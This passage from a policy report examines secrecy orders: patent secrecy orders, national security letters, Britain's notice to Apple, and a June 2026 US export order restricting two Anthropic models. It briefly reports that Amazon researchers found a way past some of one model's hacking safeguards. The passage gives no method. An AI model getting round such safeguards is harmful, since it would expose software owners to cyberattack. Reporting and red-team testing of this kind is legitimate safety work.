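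| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The earlier rows come from the Federation's annual reports, including *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013) and its notices for fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2017. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's video, gives the 2025 total and the number of private inventors. The new and lifted orders for 2025 match the change in the total and come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its stated date.

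More orders are now in force than at the end of 1958, when there were 6,149. The increase in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, with 168 new orders, and the Air Force, with 113. The published figures don't include a reason for it.

Since 2020 the agencies have lifted fewer than 1% of orders each year, and in 2021 they lifted none. Military technology may stay sensitive for decades, or officials may renew orders out of habit, as the 1979 review suggests they once did. The statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because the agencies do not publish their reasons. It is also unclear what happens to inventions after release. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one.

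### "John Doe" orders

Most secrecy orders cover inventions made in government laboratories or by contractors, so they largely restrict the government and the companies it hires. The rest apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. Officials on the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, which handled patent secrecy for the military, called these inventors "John Does". They received 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 and about half of those in 2018, but only one in 2022 and none in 2024.

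A contractor on a classified project expects secrecy and has usually been paid for the work, but a private inventor may have no warning of a secrecy order. Before filing, the inventor can either publish the idea freely and give up ownership, or seek a patent and risk an order. The House committee believed this weighted the system heavily against people outside the defence community.

Even a short secrecy order can do lasting damage. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, had developed an explosive that used rubber as a binder. He applied for a patent in 1955, when the United Mine Workers was interested in paying for the explosive's production. A secrecy order was in force from March 1956 to April 1957. Moore testified that it "totally ended" the union's interest, because he could no longer tell new people how the explosive worked. He never learned which agency had asked for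 the order. The standard form did not name the agency until April 1980, so recipients could not tell whose judgement to dispute.

### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a device for enciphering computer data with funding from the National Science Foundation. The foundation that managed the university's patents applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida, the patent foundation and a graduate student received a secrecy order by post. It included no reason, end date or method of appeal. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had requested the order during a wider dispute with academic cryptographers.

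The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation. Before a reply came, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the order, and newspapers across the country soon followed. On 15 June, eight weeks after the date of the order, Davida received a one-paragraph notice that lifted it.

Publicity may not have been the only cause. That July, Bremer, the patent foundation's lawyer, wrote that the foundation had not used the formal remedies. He credited contacts made by the university's administration, after which the officials behind the order reconsidered it. The contacts and the press coverage came in the same few weeks, so nobody can say which mattered more. Both depended on Davida having a university's support and being free to say he was under an order.

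In the same period, Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. They too received a secrecy order and protested it. As Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the press reported both cases widely, and the government lifted the scrambler order in October 1978.

The government imposed this order even though the NSA's own specialists had doubted the case for it. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency evaluated the scrambler in April 1978, and neither its research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications thought the invention should be classified. One senior official noted that it relied on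 well-known techniques and that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late for secrecy orders.

Withdrawing an order under public pressure does not prove that it was a mistake, since an embarrassed agency might also drop a sound one. In Nicolai's case, though, the internal record supports the critics. In Davida's case, the best evidence is the NSA director's remark that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had published in academic journals. The remark does not establish that the device was harmless, but it shows that the order could have kept the device secret only because Davida had sought a patent. By June, the order had made the obscure invention famous.

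In both cases, the error was corrected because people outside the secrecy system found out and objected, not through the annual renewal or the appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An applicant without a university's support or a reporter's attention is much less likely to draw such objections, and an applicant who cannot describe the invention will struggle to convince a reporter that the order is absurd.

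Errors can also persist when everyone involved has a clearance. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron, a Michigan company, made for the F-111 aircraft. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap tile that nobody could cheaply destroy, and it complained that it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that the material existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

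### Compensation

Under section 183 of the Act, an applicant can claim compensation for damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The right begins when the Patent Office says it would grant the patent but for the order, so an applicant whose invention does not qualify for a patent receives nothing. The claim goes first to the agency that requested the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more.

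Few applicants have sought compensation. Defense Department witnesses told the House committee of 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten, settled three before a lawsuit and settled five during litigation. Five more were in court, one had led to a special bill in Congress, and the rest were pending. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

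The largest known payments went to large companies whose radar inventions the government had used. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus licence fees of up to $2.9 million over the next twelve years. General Electric received $1.275 million in 1977. Both inventions had been secret from 1941 to 1945, but the money was largely for use and infringement, so these cases are weak evidence of what an inventor can recover for the secrecy itself.

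Applicants have difficulty proving that a secrecy order alone has caused them damage. Hansen points out that an invention that has never reached the market has no sales record, and the order may be the reason it never reached the market. Defence agencies have gone further, arguing that an applicant whose only possible customer is the government suffers no loss if the government decides not to use the invention.

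In a more recent case, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014 after the Air Force had a secrecy order placed on their invention, a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The court dismissed their constitutional claim because the order was no longer in force, but in December 2015 the government paid them $63,000 to end the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

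*Farag v. DTRA*, decided in 2007, involved an inventor who wanted a secrecy order. Farag had applied for a patent on a cheap method of separating uranium isotopes and asked for secrecy. When the defence and energy departments refused, Farag sued to stop publication and later added a demand for $500 million. The court found the danger that someone would read the application and cause a nuclear disaster "too remote and generalized" to support the suit.

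### Why the Act reaches little of frontier AI

The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government restrict only inventions disclosed in patent applications. An AI laboratory that keeps a training method as a trade secret files no application, so examiners have nothing to screen and the government cannot issue an order. The same is true of a model's weights, which a company can protect by keeping them on its own servers. No one would patent the discovery that a model can help someone break into a power station, either. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this gap by treating nuclear weapons data as "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created.

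AI researchers who do seek patents may publish first. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, and an agency is unlikely to order secrecy for something anyone can already read. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this problem worse. An inventor who publishes early now gains some protection against a rival who later publishes the same idea, so the law rewards the kind of disclosure that secrecy orders are meant to prevent.

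The Act can still reach some AI work, such as a contractor's targeting software or a new chip design that a company wants to patent. An order would forbid the company to disclose the invention but would not, by its terms, forbid it to use the method in private, so a laboratory could keep training more capable models with it. This makes the Act a weak precedent for the proposal, described earlier, that AI organisations submit their results for review before publication. That scheme would need a duty to submit, which the Act lacks. If Congress widened the Act to cover more AI patents without adding such a duty, laboratories would have another reason to keep their methods as trade secrets.

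## National security letters and gag orders

The government uses national security letters to obtain customer records, not technical secrets, but they are relevant to hazardous knowledge because they are the most litigated American system for hiding a government order from the public. George Davida could talk about his patent secrecy order, but a company that receives a national security letter usually must keep it secret. Judges and members of Congress have argued for two decades over how long this secrecy may last and who must justify it.

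### The letter and the gag

*Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* (18 U.S.C. § 2709) lets the FBI use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a telephone or internet company. Other statutes cover bank and credit records. The FBI's director can issue a letter, as can a designated official who is at least a deputy assistant director at headquarters or a special agent in charge of a field office. Whoever issues the letter must name a specific person, account or telephone number and certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying.

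The gag order requires a separate certification, by an official of the same rank, that disclosure "may result" in danger to national security, interference with an investigation, interference with diplomatic relations, or danger to someone's life or safety. The company may then tell only the people it needs to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves. The gag binds all of them too. The statute lets the FBI ask for their names, except the lawyer's.

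Appeals judge Ikuta (2022) likened these letters, in *In re National Security Letter*, to the subpoenas that other federal agencies issue without a judge's approval. Section 2709 contains no penalty, so the FBI must ask a court to enforce a letter. The court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. A separate statute makes it a crime to knowingly break the gag order with intent to obstruct an investigation.

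Section 3511 gives a recipient two ways to contest the gag. The recipient can petition a court or use reciprocal notice, which means telling the government that it wants a court to review the order. After receiving this notice, the government has 30 days to apply to a court and must support its application with specific facts. Reciprocal notice spares the recipient the cost of starting a lawsuit and leaves the government to prove that silence is necessary. The judge can read classified evidence that the recipient never sees, and must keep the gag in place if there is good reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The recipient must stay silent until the court rules.

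### Nicholas Merrill's eleven years

Recipients had almost none of these protections in February 2004, when the FBI sent a letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. The law forbade him to tell anyone about the letter, with no stated exception for lawyers, and set out no way to challenge it in court. Merrill consulted lawyers anyway and sued as "John Doe". A district judge struck the law down that September.

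Congress amended the law in 2006, before the appeal was over. A recipient could now consult a lawyer and ask a court to lift the gag. But if a sufficiently senior official certified that disclosure might do harm, the judge had to treat the certification as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith, so few recipients could have won. Later that year the FBI dropped its demand for Merrill's records but kept the gag. In an anonymous article for the *Washington Post* in March 2007, Merrill wrote that he would have told members of Congress about his experience while they were debating the law if he had been free to speak.

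The federal appeals court in New York decided his case, *Doe v. Mukasey*, in December 2008. It struck down the rule on conclusive certification and held that the government, not the recipient, had to start the court case. The government had complained that it could not file a lawsuit for each of tens of thousands of letters, so the court proposed reciprocal notice, under which the government would have to sue only when a recipient objected. The court suggested giving the recipient ten days to object, the government 30 days to file and the judge 60 days to decide.

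Merrill won the case, but in October 2009 the district judge applied the new standard and left the gag in place. A settlement in August 2010 let Merrill say that he was John Doe, six and a half years after the letter arrived, but he could not describe everything the FBI had asked for. The judge ordered the rest of the gag lifted in 2015, and it ended on 30 November, more than eleven years after it began and nine years after the FBI dropped its demand.

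Merrill could then publish the full list of records the FBI had requested, which included a customer's web browsing history and online purchases. Few readers of the statute would have considered these billing records. The gag had therefore hidden the FBI's interpretation of its own powers as well as the details of one investigation, and Congress had amended the law in 2006 without hearing from Merrill about either.

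### The 2015 reforms and the Ninth Circuit

The FBI began to offer reciprocal notice before Congress required it. In letters sent between 2011 and 2013, it promised to start a court case within 30 days of an objection. The USA FREEDOM Act, which took effect on 2 June 2015, wrote this promise into law. It also replaced the conclusive certification with a requirement for specific facts.

The Act required the Attorney General to set up regular reviews of existing gags. Under the procedures adopted that November, a gag ends when the FBI closes the investigation, or three years after the investigation began, unless the FBI decides that the legal standard for secrecy still applies. This is better than the system for patent secrecy orders, which an agency can renew every year without limit, but the FBI still reviews its own decisions. If it keeps a gag after both reviews, the procedures schedule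 no further review, and the recipient has to go to court to challenge it.

The telephone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company CloudFlare, which together had received five letters between 2011 and 2013, challenged the new law in court. A district judge in San Francisco had held the earlier version unconstitutional in 2013 but suspended her ruling while the government appealed. After Congress changed the law, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent the case back to the district court. In 2016 the district judge upheld the new version, but she set aside the gags on two of CREDO's letters because the government had not adequately justified them.

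The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in July 2017. Judge Ikuta treated the gag as a restriction on the content of speech, which the government must show is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and concluded that it met this test. Ikuta interpreted the words "may result" in the law to require a reasonable likelihood of harm rather than a bare possibility, and gave weight to the recipient's access to a judge. The court amended the opinion in May 2022 and declined to rehear the case. Chief Judge Mary Murguia agreed with the result but disagreed with Ikuta about whether the gag was a prior restraint, a question that matters more for bans on technical information.

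The law as written supports the court's confidence in judicial review better than this case does. CREDO had been silent about its 2011 letter for about five years when, during the second appeal, the FBI closed the investigation and let the company say it had received the letter. CREDO still could not identify the customer. CloudFlare's gag on one letter ended the same way, but CloudFlare was allowed to name the account. Its other letter remained fully secret.

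### What the auditors found

The recipient of a national security letter can challenge the gag order but usually cannot tell whether the FBI had a proper reason to request the records, because only the FBI has the investigation file. An outside auditor with access to those files found the most serious problems.

In March 2007 the Justice Department's Inspector General published *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters*, an audit that Congress had ordered. The FBI made 143,074 requests through these letters from 2003 to 2005, according to its own incomplete records, and identified 26 possible violations of the rules in that period. The auditors examined 293 letters in 77 case files at four field offices and found 22 more possible violations that the FBI had not reported. Some were minor, and some were the fault of companies that sent records the FBI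 hadn't asked for. The Inspector General found no criminal misconduct.

One headquarters unit had also bypassed national security letters. It obtained records on about 3,000 phone numbers from three telephone companies by sending at least 739 "exigent letters," which cited emergencies and often promised that subpoenas would follow. In some cases there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena.

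A second audit, in March 2008, looked at gags under the amended law. Congress had asked for a judgement in each case, but secrecy had become the default. The FBI had imposed a gag in 97% of the letters in a random sample from 2006, and about 5% of the internal approval memos failed to explain adequately why secrecy was needed.

### Letters in 2025

The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. One letter can contain several requests. If the FBI requests information about three email addresses in one letter, for example, that counts as one letter and three requests.

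| Year | Letters | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,941 | 32,617 |
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 |

The figures for 2022 come from ODNI's previous report. Letters fell by 18% in 2025 and requests by 22%. ODNI attributes changes in its statistics to factors such as world events and operational priorities, but gives no specific reason for these declines.

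The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans and 14,004 about 3,819 foreigners. Another 7,680 requests sought only basic subscriber details, for 1,690 people whose nationality the FBI did not have to report. Some people may be counted more than once, because the FBI counts different spellings of a name separately.

Neither publication gives the number of gags, of recipients who objected, or of gags the FBI lifted after a review. So although the public can see how often the FBI uses the letters, it cannot tell whether the safeguards on secrecy work.

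Companies can publish their own figures, but only in broad ranges. The narrowest ranges start at 0 to 99 and cover a whole year, so a company that received no letters and one that received 90 can publish the same range. Twitter wanted to publish more exact figures for the government demands it received in the second half of 2013, but the FBI decided that the totals were classified and allowed only a redacted report. Twitter sued and lost in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*.

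### The notice to Apple

Britain has had a similar dispute over an order whose effects customers could see. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice first, while American letters need no such approval. The company may not reveal the notice without the Home Secretary's permission.

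On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice in January. *The Times* then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed it. The notice concerned data that customers store on Apple's servers. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for most of this data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data or hand it to the police. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month without explaining why. The Record pointed out that if the reason was a notice, the law prohibited Apple from saying so.

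Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. The Home Secretary asked the tribunal to keep the hearing off its public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, refused the request, calling an entirely secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step". They heard the Home Secretary's arguments in private, and on 7 April 2025 they published Apple's name and the subject of the case. They did not say whether the press reports were accurate. Officially, Apple was suing over the power to issue notices, but nobody could confirm that it had received one.

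In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then America's director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The Home Office continued to neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepted this position in a February 2026 decision on a freedom of information request, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

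The tribunal took a different view on 19 November 2026. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The legal test favoured the government, since the tribunal must ordinarily accept the Home Secretary's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational or contains some other legal error. But the government's evidence, as described in Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), was weak. The Home Secretary said that an investigation had identified no government source for the press reports, but did not explain what it had involved. She also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done damage.

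The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides. The government had also let Apple brief members of the American administration. These disclosures made it hard for the government to argue that confirming the notice would tell an enemy anything new.

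This reasoning gives other companies limited help, because the tribunal might well have upheld the secrecy if officials had kept quiet. The ruling does not establish that a company may reveal a notice nobody has leaked. The tribunal also agreed that publishing the notice's content and all of the evidence would damage national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). After the two sides exchange evidence, it will decide which details to release. It has not yet ruled whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

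The government had insisted for almost two years that confirming the notice's existence would be dangerous. On the day of the ruling, a government spokesperson acknowledged the notice and publicly defended the policy, saying that it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

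The secrecy may also have kept information from legislators. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to discuss the matter with the Vice President and the Attorney General but had explicitly forbidden it to do so with Congress.

### Safeguards for an AI directive

Disclosing a national security letter can warn a suspect, but a directive about a dangerous AI model may not involve one. If the directive makes a company withdraw a model, customers will notice, as they did when Apple withdrew its encryption feature. The government might still have good reason to hide the technique that makes the model dangerous, but this would not justify hiding the directive's existence. The British tribunal made this distinction when it confirmed that the notice existed but kept its content secret.

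A directive could have a time limit. The FBI's procedures link the end of a gag to the end of an investigation, and a directive about an AI model might similarly end when the fault is repaired. A fixed date would also be necessary, because some faults may never be repaired and an agency can forget about an old order. EFF (2019), a digital rights group whose lawyers represented CREDO and CloudFlare, proposed limiting the gag on a national security letter to 30 days. That might be too short to repair a serious fault, but a judge could extend the period if the government showed that it needed more time. Merrill's gag would probably not have continued for nine years after the FBI's demand ended if the government had needed to renew it in court.

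Reciprocal notice would also suit AI companies if its deadlines were binding. A telephone company loses little by staying silent while a judge considers its objection, but an AI company might lose customers every week without being able to explain why. The 2015 Act provides only that judges "should rule expeditiously". The timetable in *Doe v. Mukasey* would produce a decision within about 100 days of the order, and an AI directive could make that timetable binding. The government would still have to present specific facts, so reciprocal notice would be of little use if officials could issue a directive without recording any.

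The rules on permitted statistics would need more adjustment. Reporting in a range of 0 to 99 conceals very little when the FBI issues thousands of letters a year, but if the government issued only a handful of AI directives, the same range would hide whether there had been any. Exact figures from each company could reveal which companies had received one. The government could avoid this by publishing a single annual total for the whole industry, along with the number of objections and the number of directives it had lifted. Reports on national security letters omit those last two figures, which would help outsiders judge whether anyone was using the safeguards.

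The right to consult a lawyer is the easiest safeguard to copy, and the rule that the FBI cannot demand the lawyer's name is worth copying too. But a lawyer alone could not judge whether a model is as dangerous as the government believes. The exception for people who help a company comply might cover the company's own engineers, but probably not an outside expert hired to dispute the government's finding. An AI directive should let the company consult such an expert, with a security clearance if necessary. It should also let the company speak privately to the relevant committees of Congress. Merrill could not do this and, according to the legislators, neither could Apple.

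## Private export-licensing letters and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export law to order Anthropic to restrict two of its AI models. Export law has few of the safeguards that now apply to national security letters. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which privately imposed an export licence requirement on the models. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer within hours. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, in return for commitments that also cover models Anthropic had not yet released.

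### How the letters work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, and most of the restrictions are public. An exporter checks its product against a control list and its customer against lists of restricted parties, then applies for a licence if the rules require one.

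An is-informed letter imposes an extra requirement on its recipient alone. According to BIS (2024) guidance to exporters, each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, how the bureau will judge applications, and how to apply. The bureau also sends milder private notices. A "red flag" letter, for example, warns a company that a customer may have illegally passed on earlier purchases. The company can go ahead with a sale once it has resolved the doubt, whereas a company with an is-informed letter needs a licence even if it believes the sale is harmless.

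The bureau can send a letter based on its own assessment of risk. Section 744.22 of the Regulations, the BIS rule on military intelligence, ordinarily requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will go to a military intelligence service in China, Russia or one of several other named countries. Under paragraph (b), the bureau can require a licence for specific exports even without that knowledge if it sees "an unacceptable risk" of such use or diversion. The rule does not require the bureau to show the exporter its evidence. Officials can also give this notice publicly, in the Federal Register.

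An export-licensing letter can take effect at once. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts export controls from that procedure. It also exempts them from the provisions people normally use to challenge an agency in court.

Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum from January 2025 as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the bureau can also bar a violator from exporting anything. These limits apply to each violation, so an AI company that kept serving foreign customers could face very large penalties if the bureau counted every customer separately. It therefore has good reason to restrict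 more than the letter requires.

The recipient can apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. A chipmaker with one suspicious buyer can do that, but an AI company would struggle to, because nearly all of its millions of customers have nothing to do with military intelligence.

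### Who keeps the letters private

The published rules on is-informed letters do not appear to forbid recipients to disclose them. Neither section 744.22 nor the bureau's guidance mentions a duty of silence, whereas the statute on national security letters sets out a gag and a procedure for imposing it. Other laws would protect any classified details in a letter. Otherwise, secrecy depends on whether the government or the recipient chooses to disclose the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish the letters. A company might stay silent because it does not want customers to know that officials connect its products with a foreign army, or because it does not want to annoy the agency that decides its licence applications.

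A publicly traded company often has to disclose a letter anyway, because it must tell investors about a serious threat to sales. On 26 August 2022, the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Five days later, Nvidia reported this in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022), and warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its competitor AMD reported restrictions the same evening, according to Fortune (2022).

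In 2025, Nvidia also disclosed a licence requirement for its H20 chip, and suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, disclosed that they had received letters. Disclosure probably did little to weaken these controls, because the exporters already needed licences by the time Chinese buyers heard about the requirements.

Specialists disagree about how often the bureau uses the letters. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), which learned of Nvidia's letter from the company's filing, called them rare. Just Security describes their use for chips and chipmaking equipment as fairly regular and says they often precede broader public restrictions. Both descriptions could be accurate for their time. The government does not publish the letters, so outsiders cannot count them as they can patent secrecy orders and national security letters.

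A private letter can stop a shipment quickly while officials spend months writing a general rule. Such a letter is easiest to justify when the item is a physical product, the suspect buyer is known and a rule will follow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one against a service already in use around the world.

### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to defend software and networks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A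 person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Their report reached the government. The two sides give different accounts of what happened next.

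An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only when this failed (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked the company to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

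These accounts are at least partly compatible, since a company that considered a fault trivial might well refuse to withdraw a product over it. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to respond, but the Reuters report implies that the administration first contacted the company about the matter on Friday 12 June, the day of the order. If so, the administration tried for less than a day to settle the matter by request.

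At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including any release to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules count engineers on work visas as foreign persons, though not lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic also needed licences to give its own staff on such visas access to the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

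Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit by one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic's own account, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), does not mention a grace period. The company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension cut off American citizens, whom the order did not bar from using the models, and organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software.

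Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood from its conversations that the problem was the bypass. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

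Anthropic could fix a bypass, but only the government could strengthen its own systems, and the risk of foreign spying might never end. The letter contained no technical details, so Anthropic could not tell from it what would be enough to get the requirement lifted. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a trade-press summary, the requirement was to stay in force until the bureau replaced it with another letter. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, lapses after a year if no agency renews it.

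The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it that night. Reuters saw a copy the following Monday, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. About a week after the order, the government had still given no official explanation, according to a press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Without the company's statement and the leak, customers would not have known why two models had disappeared, and lawyers could not have examined the grounds for the order.

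Negotiations began almost at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

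On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the concern was who could use the model, because the government could approve a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

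The exemption for Anthropic's staff came late. The order was meant to get a fault repaired, so it should have exempted them from the start. Rozenshtein had warned on 15 June that a control covering foreign employees might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls by letter and in a public post, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reproduces the post. In it, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say how those risks had changed.

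Anthropic's main evidence that the order was excessive comes from giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. In the exposure model described earlier, the rediscovery lag for those results was already zero, so attackers could still get them from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

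Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers reported. A method that produces harmless results in one test might produce worse ones in another, and an official could reasonably want to know that before millions more people tried it. This could justify a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker justification for 18 days, especially when the testers had to work out from conversations what the government feared.

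### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The section, as published on FindLaw, lets the department impose temporary controls by telling an individual exporter that it needs a licence, so Congress clearly expected the department to send private notices.

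But the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the President to lead a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, and whether controls would slow its spread or hold back American work on it. The process must also include a period for public comment. The letter came only three days after Fable 5's release, so the department could not have completed this process for these models after their release. It might argue that an earlier review had covered AI in general, but then it could have named the review.

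The exemption from ordinary rulemaking may not solve the problem. It frees the department from the comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 4817 has its own comment requirement.

Two other provisions of section 4817 fit the order badly. One requires the Secretary to consider lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users when setting the level of control. The other forbids controls under the section on anything that section 1702(b) of the same title protects, which includes "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify as informational materials, but treats this as a limit on the Treasury's sanctions rather than on export rules. Because section 4817 refers to section 1702(b), the protection also limits any control based on section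 4817.

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Regulations, the rule on military intelligence. BIS introduced these controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. They concern a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the letter restricted every foreign person, so even an employee in Canada or Britain needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the rule unprecedented.

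The department can partly defend the order's breadth, because the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, and a spy can open an account from a friendly country. Anthropic had admitted that it could not verify its users' nationality, so a ban limited to the named countries might have been easy to evade. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis. But paragraph (b) authorises a licence requirement for "specific exports", and a requirement covering every transfer to every foreigner hardly seems specific. The difficulty of verifying users also doesn't justify including Anthropic's own employees, since the company knew who they were.

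### Whether using a model counts as an export

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. A customer of Fable 5 sends a request to a server that Anthropic controls and receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might treat as the export.

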